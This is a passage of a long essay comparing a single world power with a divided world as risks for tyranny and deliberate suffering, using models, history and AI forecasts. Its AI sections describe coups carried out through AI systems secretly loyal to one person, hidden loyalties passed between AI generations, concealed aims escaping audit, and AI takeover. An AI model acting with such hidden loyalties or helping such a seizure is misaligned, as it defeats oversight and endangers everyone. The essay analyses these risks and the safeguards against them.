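80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more sceptical that a regime could make itself permanent, because it would have to overcome serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. This is less reassuring if totalitarians take control of an existing world government than if a dictatorship in one country tries to take over the others, because no other countries would be left to resist them.

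### From an elected government to a tyranny

Caplan expects countries to unite gradually and peacefully over a few centuries, much as the European Economic Community grew into the European Union. The danger would come later, when someone won office lawfully and then dismantled the constitution. Such a leader might appoint loyalists to the courts and the electoral commission, silence critics and finally stop holding fair elections. In a world of many countries, exiles, foreign journalists and trading partners can make each step harder, but a world government's police could reach all of the leader's opponents.

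Voters might not do much to prevent a totalitarian takeover. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was only 31% in the countries most likely to join an international project to build advanced AI. But approving of strong leaders in general is very different from voting for a tyrant, and voters around the world would disagree about which leader they wanted. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would be worse in a world state.

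Preventing the misuse of powerful technologies may require worldwide monitoring and enforcement, and 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that do this. Whoever took over an agency that could inspect every laboratory and overrule every national government would already have some of the powers of a police state. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could lead people to accept a world government and, through it, totalitarianism. He concedes that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, but he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction.

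### Coups that need few helpers

A coup is faster, but until now it has required many accomplices. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to carry out an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this constraint and let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They estimate that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030.

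The most direct method is to make the machines loyal to the person in charge. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to replace soldiers with robots because a rival power is doing the same. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. When the two conflict, some robots follow an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The plotters don't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

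The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a new generation that appears to serve the public but secretly serves that person. Each generation could then pass the hidden loyalty to the next, until the army and the government were using systems that would turn against them. Researchers have already trained AI systems to conceal their aims, but only in basic ways that are easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues think detection may become much harder, especially if auditors have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

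A third danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI systems for themselves. They could use them to design weapons, plan a coup or find legal weaknesses in a constitution. The new ruler could then replace even close allies with machines, which would make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. Many cruel orders have depended on people willing to carry them out. A sadist who commanded machines would not have to find thousands of willing torturers or worry that they might rebel.

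A coup in one country could also produce a single world power. In 2008 Caplan thought it highly implausible that the inventor of a new technology could keep it exclusive long enough to dominate the world, because modern communications would spread it too quickly. Davidson and colleagues take this possibility more seriously. They argue that once AI systems can do AI research, the leading project could improve fast enough to gain an enormous lead over its rivals.

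Forethought considers what would happen if the first organisation to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, gained such a lead. Its governing board would decide whom the systems obeyed. The organisation might be able to disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building comparable systems, which would effectively make it a world government. The likelihood of this depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how much the leader relies on outsiders, all of which are unknown. Other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening war or withholding components for making computer chips.

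Keeping the world divided would therefore not be enough to prevent a totalitarian single power, because one might emerge within a few years. But Davidson and colleagues note that if the plotters controlled only one state, other states could prevent them from making their rule permanent, unless treaties forbade interference. They also think safeguards could make such coups very unlikely. These include audits for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards before seizing power, so they would have to be in place early and not depend on any one person's consent.

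### Whether a larger prize attracts worse people

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading AI among many actors, argues that giving one organisation ultimate power would cause an intense struggle to control it, and that malevolent people would often win because they would be willing to be ruthless. If so, the chance that a single power is cruel (p1) would be higher than the chance that an ordinary state is.

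This argument has some merit. Most personal wants are quickly satisfied, so the chance to rule the whole world instead of one country should mainly attract people whose aims have no natural limit. Some of these aims are terrible and others are very good, so both saints and fanatics would probably be overrepresented among the contenders. The claim that worse people would win also depends on the assumption that ruthlessness helps contenders win.

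Reaching the top of a world state would probably also involve more contests than reaching the top of a country. Suppose that 1 in 100 ambitious politicians is cruel and that being cruel doubles the odds of winning each contest. After three contests, about 7% of the winners are cruel, and after five, about 24%. If voters and colleagues instead noticed cruelty and it halved the odds each time, only about 1 winner in 3,000 would be cruel after five contests. More contests therefore magnify the effect of any trait that changes the odds of winning. Ruthlessness plausibly helps people win violent struggles but might hurt them in open elections with a free press, so how a single power formed could matter more than how much power its leader would hold.

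### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose totalitarians have a constant chance h of capturing the world government each year, and nobody can ever remove them. The chance that they have captured it after T years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. If h is 0.1%, this is about 10% after a century and 63% after 1,000 years. Caplan's 25% over 1,000 years would correspond to a yearly risk of about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,500. The world government he imagines would exist for only part of that time, so the yearly risk while it existed would have to be higher.

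The total is so large because the capture is permanent. If people had a yearly chance g of overthrowing the regime, and totalitarians could later try again, the world would spend a fraction h/(h + g) of its time under totalitarian rule in the long run. With h at 0.1% and regimes that last fifty years on average (g = 2%), that fraction is just under 5%. The fraction rises to 50% if regimes last 1,000 years on average, and it approaches 100% if they never fall.

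If the world state were instead divided into two hundred states of equal population, each with an independent yearly risk of 0.1%, there would be an 18% chance of totalitarians capturing at least one of them in a given year. But the expected share of people affected would still be 0.1%, as in the basic model. A world state lowers that share only if its own yearly risk is lower than that of a typical state.

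Federal checks might make the yearly risk of totalitarian capture much lower for a world state than for an ordinary state. Suppose the risk is 0.5% for an ordinary state and 0.05% for the world state. If totalitarian regimes in ordinary states last forty years on average, about 17% of humanity lives under one at any time. The world state starts out far better, but its capture is permanent. After about 365 years, the chance that totalitarians control it passes 17%. After about 750 years, assuming a constant population, the expected total of person-years lived under totalitarian rule is higher in the world state than in the divided world. A tenfold lower risk would therefore delay this outcome by several centuries but would not prevent it.

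This conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If it began at 0.1% a year and fell steadily, halving every century, the total chance of capture would never exceed about 13%, however long the government lasted. Constitutions sometimes become more secure with age, as people get used to them and rival factions learn to accept defeat. It is hard to know whether a world government would follow that pattern for thousands of years or whether its defenders would eventually grow careless.

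A divided world could also fall permanently under one tyranny. If one tyranny had a 0.05% chance each year of conquering all the other powers, it would have a 39% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. Bostrom similarly suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present division does. Caplan replied that a democratic world government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and that no free countries would then be left to act as a safety valve. Which of them is right depends on whether, in any given year, a divided world is more likely to be conquered than a democratic world government is to become totalitarian.

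### A world government that cannot correct its errors

The economist Robin Hanson worries about decay, which does not require anyone to be cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that many kinds of systems innovate and grow while others decay and die, and suggests that global governance may increase the risk of decay for the whole world system. If many societies make different mistakes, some may survive and others can learn from them, whereas a world government's mistake affects everyone at once.

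Incompetence offers some protection against this. Hanson thinks that governments of the present kind become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and that a world government of this kind would probably not last long. This weakens Caplan's case for permanence, which is that a regime without rivals can survive stagnation. A government that cannot feed its soldiers or collect its taxes may break apart even if nobody attacks it. A cruel but incompetent world state might collapse into several smaller states, some of them free.

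In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers how this protection might fail. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve those goals, and he believes it could make very large governments effective. If a world government used it to stay in power for as long as possible and keep its residents content, it might prevent any rival from emerging while humanity drifted comfortably towards extinction. The people in this example hardly suffer, but the same competence could serve a government whose goal was to punish. No rival could replace that government, and its efficiency would remove the usual hope that a bad government will eventually fail.

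In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that weak government has left many things to competition, which helped societies adapt. Under stronger government, he argues, places that pursued harmful goals would decline faster, while places with good goals could do far better than now. He expects this greater variation to be useful in the long run, though the transition may be painful. His optimism seems to depend on having several governments, so that the successful ones can outlast or inspire the others. If the world's only government chose a bad goal, there would be no successful alternative.

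### Federal safeguards and the risks of disunity

One reply is that a world government need not concentrate power in one place. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions to reduce the danger of going wrong. If one province became cruel, people could move to another, and the federal authorities could intervene. This would restore several of the safeguards on his list, but only while the central government remained good. A totalitarian government that controlled the only army could abolish the provinces' independence, although this might be slow and difficult if they had their own police, courts and taxes.

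Two readers debated this point on Econlib (2005), an economics website where Caplan previewed his chapter. Herb Kahler argued that a carefully planned world federation would be hard to capture because its institutions would balance one another. He added that a would-be despot would have no large army to take over and no foreign enemy to justify special powers, which dictators often demand. James replied that governments already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

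Caplan's own chapter gives some support to Kahler's point about enemies. It cites Orwell's idea that totalitarian states at war prop one another up by keeping their people fervent. A world government would have no foreign enemy to serve that purpose, but it could still invent traitors and saboteurs at home, as Stalin did. The lack of a large army would also be less of an obstacle if a small group could quickly build one out of machines.

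A world without a common government would suffer in other ways. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complains that people who study catastrophes have a strong libertarian bias, and says they need to weigh the risks of government against those of anarchy. A world government might prevent nuclear war and deal better with pandemics, and many people would accept some risk of tyranny in return.

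A pandemic that killed everyone would be a catastrophe, but it would not be deliberate cruelty, and it would end all future cruelty by humans. Preventing human extinction is good for other reasons, but it does not in itself reduce expected deliberate suffering. A world government would reduce expected deliberate suffering only if it prevented enough torture, persecution and wartime atrocities by independent powers to outweigh the risk of a permanent tyranny.

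## The case for a single power: stopping cruelty and war everywhere

The independence that protects free countries from a tyrant next door also protects the tyrant. In a divided world, a few cruel governments might last forever because nobody else is both able and willing to remove them. Rival powers also fight wars and build weapons against one another, and a single authority might be able to stop both.

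### Cruel regimes that nobody removes

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, which limits the harm they can do. But if fanatics kept the same small share forever after humanity had settled space, they could harm vastly more people. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites Bostrom's estimate that 10²³ biological humans could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. One percent of that is 10²¹ people, more than a hundred billion times as many as are alive now.

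A cruel power that ruled everything would have a hundred times as many potential victims as one that ruled 1%. The risk of small cruel enclaves therefore supports having a single power only if such enclaves are fairly likely to form and last.

One reason to expect fanatical regimes to last is that people have not managed to overthrow the most totalitarian ones from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. The regimes of North Korea and Iran, founded in 1948 and 1979, were still in power in early 2026. Nonviolent protest has toppled many other governments, including those of the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011, but neither seems to have followed a fanatical ideology. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell around 1989, though at least partly because Gorbachev had begun reforms in Moscow.

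These are only a handful of cases, and the category is slightly circular, because a regime that crowds have brought down tends to look less than totalitarian afterwards. Cruelty can also ease without the regime falling, as it did under Khrushchev and Deng. Still, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that advanced AI will make revolt even harder by improving surveillance, propaganda and censorship.

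If revolt fails, outsiders would have to act, but new technology or the distances of space may make territory much easier to defend than to attack, a condition strategists call defence-dominance. North Korea already has a similar advantage. It runs political prison camps where torture and summary execution are standard practice. Its economy, at about $30 billion, is roughly a thousandth the size of the American one, yet other countries don't intervene, partly because it could do enormous damage to any that did.

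A simple model shows how ability and will interact. Suppose a cruel enclave holds a share s of the world's resources and puts all of them into defence, and attackers need d units of resources to overcome each unit of the enclave's. The enclave falls only if outsiders commit more than d × s of the world's resources. If s is 1% and attackers need three units for every one, outsiders must commit about 3% of what they have. By comparison, many European countries have often spent less than 2% of their output on all forms of defence. If attackers need ten units for every one, outsiders must commit about 10%. Above ninety-nine to one, the enclave would survive even if the rest of the world committed everything it had.

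Outsiders may be unwilling to stop cruelty even when doing so would require little sacrifice. Some see intervention as colonialism, or are afraid of seeming intolerant of another religion or culture. Others care little about strangers far away, and if the victims were digital minds, many would doubt that they could suffer. The United States did not join the Second World War until late 1941, and might have stayed out if Japan had not attacked Pearl Harbor. Governments have also helped cruel regimes against a common enemy, as the Western Allies helped Stalin against Hitler.

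A single power would remove several of these obstacles. It would have no foreign borders to respect and no rivals to counter by supporting tyrants. If it had prevented anyone else from having the most destructive weapons, it wouldn't have to fear retaliation either. But its citizens might still not care enough to insist that it act. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* does not conclude that the world must disempower fanatics at any cost, because such an absolute aim would itself make war more likely.

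### How often outsiders have stopped atrocities

Since 1945, governments and armed groups have committed 43 mass atrocities that each killed at least 50,000 civilians. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) uses case studies of all 43 to classify how the killing stopped. In 16 cases, the perpetrators finished what they had set out to do. In another 16, they kept their power and goals but switched to methods that didn't rely on killing large numbers of civilians. In the remaining 11, foreign or domestic forces defeated them militarily. Neutral peacekeepers did not end any of the atrocities, and armed foreign intervention was the main cause of the ending in only four, three of which involved a change of regime.

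Rescuers also have little time. In their summary for the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, Conley and Hazlett report that atrocities that went as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, and the others 7.3 years. A world authority that debated for years before acting would arrive too late for many victims.

*When states go bad* (Bellamy, 2015) surveyed mass killings by states over a similar period and found that around half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had achieved their goals. Earlier cases fit this pattern. According to *Worse than War* (PBS, 2009), an extract from a book on mass murder, Germany stopped exterminating the Herero people of southern Africa only after killing about 80% of them.

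African Arguments' *How Genocides End* lists five genocidal or nearly genocidal regimes or campaigns that invasion ended: Nazi Germany, the killings in Bangladesh in 1971, the Khmer Rouge, Idi Amin's Uganda and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Ending genocide was not the invaders' main motive or immediate objective in any of these cases. The victims got help because their persecutors happened to have also made enemies of powerful states.

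Interventions with a declared humanitarian purpose are uncommon. The political scientists Thorsten Gromes and Matthias Dembinski tried to collect all of them, and *Humanitarian military interventions from 1947 to 2005*, published by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK), lists 31 in 59 years, or about one every two years. Kisangani and Pickering, in *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005*, recorded 447 military interventions of every kind in 17 years, or about 26 a year. The two studies define an intervention differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The figure of 31 probably overstates how often states act chiefly to save people. Gromes and Dembinski's later data set, in *Practices and outcomes of humanitarian military interventions* (2019), records the aims that interveners proclaimed, and governments often have reasons they prefer not to announce.

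This evidence bears on r, the share of the harm that people in a divided world manage to avert. Suppose all 43 atrocities would have caused equal harm if left alone, and each of the four foreign interventions prevented half the harm from one atrocity. Intervention would then have averted less than 5% of the total. If r is that low, a world under a single power loses little by having no outsiders to intervene, which weakens the main argument against a single power.

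The true figure for outside help is probably higher, because the data include only atrocities that reached 50,000 deaths and so miss any that foreign pressure prevented or stopped before that point. Conley and Hazlett also find that when perpetrators changed policy and gave up mass killing, international actors had often encouraged the change, and such endings have become more common in recent decades. Bellamy recommends changing the perpetrators' incentives or encouraging dissent among them, and warns that arming rebels can lead to a long civil war with more atrocities. A cruel world government would face no such foreign pressure, because there would be no other states to apply it.

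### Wars, arms races and Bostrom's list

War destroys lives and wealth, so two sides that reason well should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. The political scientist James Fearon argues that they sometimes fight anyway partly because states cannot bind themselves to keep such a settlement, an explanation that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adopts. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to extract more later, and the two countries fought a war that both had apparently wanted to avoid. A common authority able to punish broken agreements could have made a compromise safe.

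A world government would not remove every cause of war. Some leaders badly overestimate their chances of winning, and some groups refuse to trade away anything they hold sacred. Jews and Muslims revere the same hill in Jerusalem, for instance, and a government that can enforce contracts still could not divide it to everyone's satisfaction. Such disputes could still lead to civil war, and civil wars can be as cruel as wars between states.

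Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve but many independent powers perhaps could not. Some of them have much more to do with deliberate suffering than others.

Arms races can end in enormous destruction, and they are expensive even when they don't. Jebari and Adler put world military spending at $2.4 trillion in 2023 and describe how competition makes states careless. The Soviet Union built a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Most of the suffering from such weapons would be a by-product of trying to win or deter a war. But war also leads to prison camps, reprisals and torture, and a government that kept the peace would prevent these as well as the bombing.

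Bostrom also fears a race to settle space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. Robin Hanson's model predicts this outcome if there is no singleton. It would be a terrible waste, but it could either increase or reduce deliberate suffering, since the burned resources could have supported happy people or torture chambers. A single power that preserved them would leave more for whoever controlled it later, good or bad.

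The danger of extreme inequality is more closely connected to cruelty. One state, small elite or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then become a singleton, but argues that the world would do better to create one by agreement beforehand and divide the benefits more fairly. This argument favors one kind of single power over another, so it is persuasive if a single power is coming anyway, but much less so if the world could stay divided.

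Finally, a singleton could stop evolution from leading to a dystopia by changing which traits help individuals and groups survive and reproduce. But a vicious singleton could use the same control to breed obedience. Whether competition between powers would make their values worse is a separate dispute.

Bostrom warns against trying to impose a singleton by force while others still have significant power to resist. A war to unite the world could cause much of the suffering that a singleton is meant to prevent.

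### Whether the world will unite anyway

Jebari and Adler argue that some form of world government will probably emerge, drawing on three schools of international relations theory that usually disagree. If such a government is likely whatever people do, it may be more sensible to improve it than to oppose it.

Realists, who think states mainly seek security in a world without a common authority, have often doubted that a world state is possible. Nuclear weapons changed some of their minds. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with sole control of atomic weapons. Daniel Deudney, a later realist, expects security to come from dividing control of nuclear weapons so that nobody can use them unless several separate authorities agree.

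The constructivist Alexander Wendt, who stresses ideas and identities more than weapons, thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses it will take about 200 years. He argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, sometimes enough to risk their lives for it. Unequal arrangements are unstable because a master gets little satisfaction from the respect of someone he considers inferior, and the inferior keeps struggling for recognition. States may come to recognise one another, but any of them can still withdraw that recognition, so Wendt concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on force could guarantee recognition to everyone.

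Liberal theorists expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible, as it has within the European Union. Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and extrapolate from this growth to some form of world governance within a few centuries. This is weak evidence for such a large prediction. More trade does not necessarily lead to more shared authority, and by several measures democracy has been declining since about 2004.

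A bigger difficulty is that these arrangements differ greatly in how well they would protect people from cruelty. Jebari and Adler can treat them as roughly equivalent because their concern is human extinction, and each would make war between great powers less likely. Deudney's system would restrain governments' weapons but might not stop governments from abusing their own people. A union held together by trade might tolerate a cruel member as long as it kept the peace and paid its debts. Of the three, only Wendt's world state, which enforces the equal standing of every citizen, clearly has both the authority and the purpose needed to shut down a cruel enclave.

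The realist John Mearsheimer doubts that any of this will happen. He thinks international institutions serve the interests of powerful states and cannot overcome the rivalry between those states, and that oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyber warfare have already made distance less of an obstacle.

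Forecasts that take AI into account vary widely. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, about AI powerful enough to transform the world. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the forecast chance of a singleton fell from about 50% in 2024 to 33% on 30 August 2025. By 16 January 2026 the forecast had moved further, to a 74% chance that the world would remain multipolar. Only 59 people had taken part when the forecast was 33%, so a few people changing their minds could have caused much of the movement, and it may be decades before anyone knows the answer.

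Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives nearly the opposite forecast, with about a 70% chance that one country gains enough of a technological edge to defeat or dominate all the others. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because a country could have such an edge and decide not to use it. But they are far enough apart that it would be unwise to base plans on either.

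Torges also puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, on the same assumptions, and most of that risk involves a head of government. This is a worry for anyone hoping that a single power would protect the weak, because the quickest way to unite the world may also give ordinary people the least say in how it is run.

### War between distant civilisations

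Deudney expects shared control over weapons to be stable at least as long as there are no political actors beyond Earth. Settling space would create them, and the philosopher Phil Torres thinks this could lead to catastrophic war.

In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would gradually become different species. Natural selection would play a part, but people would change faster by redesigning their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Eventually they might be unable to read one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each civilisation would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for an attack and arm in turn. This spiral, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma, can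 lead to war even if everybody wants peace.

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought people could escape a similar trap only by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to keep order, which he called Leviathan. Torres doubts that a cosmic Leviathan could work, because its police would arrive too late. The planet Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light years away. If a massacre began there, the news would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 to get there, so help would arrive 102 years after the killing started. Even Gliese 581 d is very close by cosmic standards; the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away.

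Torres expects deterrence to fail too. There could be billions of civilisations, which would make it hard to tell whom to punish for an attack. Weapons such as redirected asteroids might destroy the victim before it could strike back, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons. A civilisation that could not rely on the threat of retaliation might attack first to protect itself.

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that reconstructs the academic paper behind this essay, accepts much of the reasoning but argues that it is much easier to show that nobody could rule out an interstellar war than to show that one is likely. Distance should make war less likely, the post argues, because Hobbes's trap depends on people competing for the same scarce goods and feeling threatened by others who might take them. Colonies with their own resources, hundreds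 of light years apart and barely in contact, would have little to fight about. The post also argues that treating every conceivable disaster as urgent can be self-defeating, because people who reason like that are the most likely to launch a pre-emptive strike. An academic reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, agrees that any strategy for space should consider suffering risks but finds the Hobbesian picture largely flawed.

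The objection about distance seems right about war, at least for colonies that really are isolated. But isolation would also protect a cruel colony from outside intervention. The two arguments for a single power, that it would stop cruelty and that it would stop war, therefore cannot both be at their strongest in the same future. If defence is much easier than attack, wars of conquest will be rare but cruel enclaves can last forever. If attack is easier, wars will be more common, but a coalition that cared enough could destroy an enclave. The worst combination is one in which powers can devastate one another's territory but not occupy it, as with nuclear states today, because cruel regimes would be safe from invasion and wars could still be ruinous.

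Torres's argument gives little support to a single power. If no government can keep order between the stars, uniting Earth will not produce one that can. Torres concludes that humanity should put off settling space for as long as possible. A world government might help with that, since independent states would find it hard to trust one another not to send out settlers, but it could do very little about what settlers became once they had left.

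A single power that did not have to send orders might escape this problem. Bostrom's definition covers both a moral code that everyone enforces and machines that all pursue the same fixed goals. Settlers could take either with them, so a ban on cruelty would already be in force wherever they landed. But the ban would have to survive the divergence Torres predicts, perhaps for millions of years. Its designers would also have to get it right before the first ships left, because a cruel or careless rule would spread just as far, and correcting it would be as hard as stopping a distant massacre.

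### The power to forbid cruelty and the power to impose it

A government strong enough to stop torture everywhere could also order it everywhere. How much this risk matters depends on how bad a world of rival powers would have been.

Let q be the share of a divided world that would be under cruel rule. Suppose a single power would forbid cruelty everywhere with probability a and impose it everywhere with probability c. Otherwise it would be indifferent and leave each region to its own rulers, so that q of the world remained cruel. Expected suffering under the single power is then c + (1 − a − c) × q, and this is less than q only if

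a / c > (1 − q) / q

If cruel rulers would hold 1% of a divided world, a single power must be more than 99 times as likely to forbid cruelty as to impose it for unification to reduce expected suffering. Even a government with a 98% chance of forbidding cruelty and a 1% chance of imposing it would fall just short. The ratio must exceed 19 if cruel rulers would hold 5% of a divided world, and 3 if they would hold a quarter. Small cruel enclaves are therefore a weak reason to unite the world, even if they would have many victims, because a cruel single power would have far more.

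Caplan estimates that a united world has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. That risk would be far too high if the aim is to reduce deliberate suffering. Even if every other outcome were a government that forbade cruelty, uniting the world would reduce deliberate suffering only if cruel rulers would otherwise control more than a quarter of the world. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the single power, since a totalitarian government would not torment everybody all the time.

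War strengthens the case for a single power. Suppose cruel rulers would hold 1% of a divided world, and that wartime atrocities and threats carried out by rivals would add as much deliberate suffering as cruel rule over another 4%. Even an indifferent single power that kept the peace would then lead to less deliberate suffering, as long as its chance of imposing cruelty everywhere was below about 4%. Preventing war may therefore be a better argument for a single power than ending cruelty in enclaves, provided that much of the suffering in future wars is deliberate.

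The formula does not estimate how likely a single power is to care, and being able to stop cruelty does not make a government want to. Most people today would rather not interfere in nature to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and a world government that answered to them might be just as unwilling to intervene for digital minds. The United States had a common government for more than seventy years while its southern states practised slavery, and that government made escape harder by passing laws to return people who fled.

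Deudney's idea of requiring several authorities to agree could make a single power less dangerous but also less useful. Suppose five authorities must all consent before the world government can use force inside a region, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to forbid cruelty and a 10% chance of wanting to impose it. The chance of a worldwide ban falls from 80% with one authority to 33% with five, because any one of them can block it. The chance of universal cruelty falls from 10% to 1 in 100,000. The government would be about 33,000 times as likely to forbid cruelty as to impose it, which is more than enough to justify having one even if cruel rulers would hold only 1% of a divided world. But if one faction captured all five authorities, their consent would no longer be independent, and the chance of universal cruelty could return to 10%.

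## The view that who rules, and by what rules, matters more than how many powers there are

A third position is that the number of powers is a poor guide to how rulers will treat people, although the cases for one power and for many both treat it as the main thing to get right. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers an elected world republic as well as a world dictatorship, and a world of twenty independent powers could consist of twenty dictatorships. The number of people who must agree before anyone may be tortured matters more to a possible victim. A dictator can order torture alone, but in a republic with a parliament and independent courts, hundreds of people might have to go along with it.

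Some people who take this view stress the character of the rulers, while others stress the rules by which they make decisions.

### Malevolent rulers

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) base this argument on rulers' character. They define malevolent people as those who clearly show a high degree of at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits: psychopathy (callousness, boldness and lack of guilt), Machiavellianism (manipulation and indifference to morality), narcissism (craving for admiration) and sadism. Some psychologists think the four traits share a common core.

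Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the failed plot of 1944, Hitler had the conspirators hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he had the film shown again and again. Watching it repeatedly in private did nothing to frighten other plotters, as a public execution might.

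Malevolent rulers are dangerous under either arrangement. Althaus and Baumann point out that if one of them gained permanent control of the world, nobody would be left to restrain that ruler's sadism. In a divided world, malevolent rulers would probably be more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargains, so their conflicts would be more likely to escalate. Keeping them out of power would therefore reduce p1, pN and t in the break-even comparison.

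In the example given there, dividing the world cut expected suffering from 0.05 to 0.03, before counting any threats. Reducing the chance of a cruel ruler from 5% to 1% would cut it to 0.01, even under a single power. On these numbers, making cruel rulers less likely would help more than dividing power, but nobody knows how to reduce the chance that much.

The historical evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also think extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against extremism or for political stability, so their essay is largely about where extra effort would be most useful.

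The best evidence for this view comes from the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm. Unlike a list of infamous dictators, this comparison holds the ideology and the state roughly constant. Still, Stalin had already destroyed most of the opposition before Khrushchev took over, so Khrushchev may have had less reason to kill.

### Greed, sadism and fanaticism

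The risk of deliberate suffering depends partly on a ruler's motives. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* singles out malevolence and ideological fanaticism because people with either may value the suffering of others for its own sake, while merely selfish people do not. Suppose a selfish ruler mistreats digital minds because that is the cheapest way to train them. Compassionate outsiders could offer resources in return for a slightly less efficient method, and both sides would gain. Such a deal would be much harder to reach with a ruler who wants the minds to suffer.

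According to the essay, both kinds of people are also likely to resist changing their minds. Fanatical ideologies usually forbid doubt. Some malevolent people would get rid of their cruel urges if they could, but others approve of theirs and see empathy as weakness. A cruel ruler might therefore be no kinder even after centuries of reflection.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics, many of whom are ready to die for their cause, from malevolent people, who are generally out for themselves. The followers of a fanatical movement are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, but its leaders almost always have strong dark traits. This combination is especially dangerous because a sadist who leads such a movement gains millions of devoted helpers who do not recognise the sadism.

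The paper makes the argument from character most starkly by comparing two universes, each inhabited by trillions of superintelligent machines that humans don't control. The machines are "super-Buddhas" in one universe and "super-Stalins" in the other. The paper predicts far more flourishing and far less suffering in the first, even though both have the same number of agents.

Who rules, and by what rules, surely matters more than how many powers there are. Anyone would prefer kind rulers to cruel ones, whatever their number. But this doesn't settle much, because people who design a political order usually can't make that choice. They don't know who will rule in a hundred years. The less they can predict or influence the character of future rulers, the more they have to rely on arrangements that limit the damage a bad one can do.

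### A human or a machine as sole ruler

One dispute is over whether a person who used AI to seize the world would do more harm as its sole ruler than an AI that seized it for itself. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, leans towards thinking that the person would.

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do evil out of sadism or revenge, and he links this explicitly to s-risks. He argues that humans evolved in conditions where selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous, while developers can try to reward only good behaviour in an AI and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. An AI with strange goals might waste the universe on something worthless, but it would have no grudge against anyone. Davidson also expects the people who would seize the world to be more self-obsessed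 and higher in dark personality traits than most.

He gives some reasons for doubt. If an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, and its values are much harder to guess than a human's. People with dark traits also often behave badly because they gain something by it. A ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less to gain by mistreating anyone, and might behave better once secure. This is some comfort about a greedy or frightened dictator, but very little about a sadist or a fanatic, who would have no reason left for restraint once secure.

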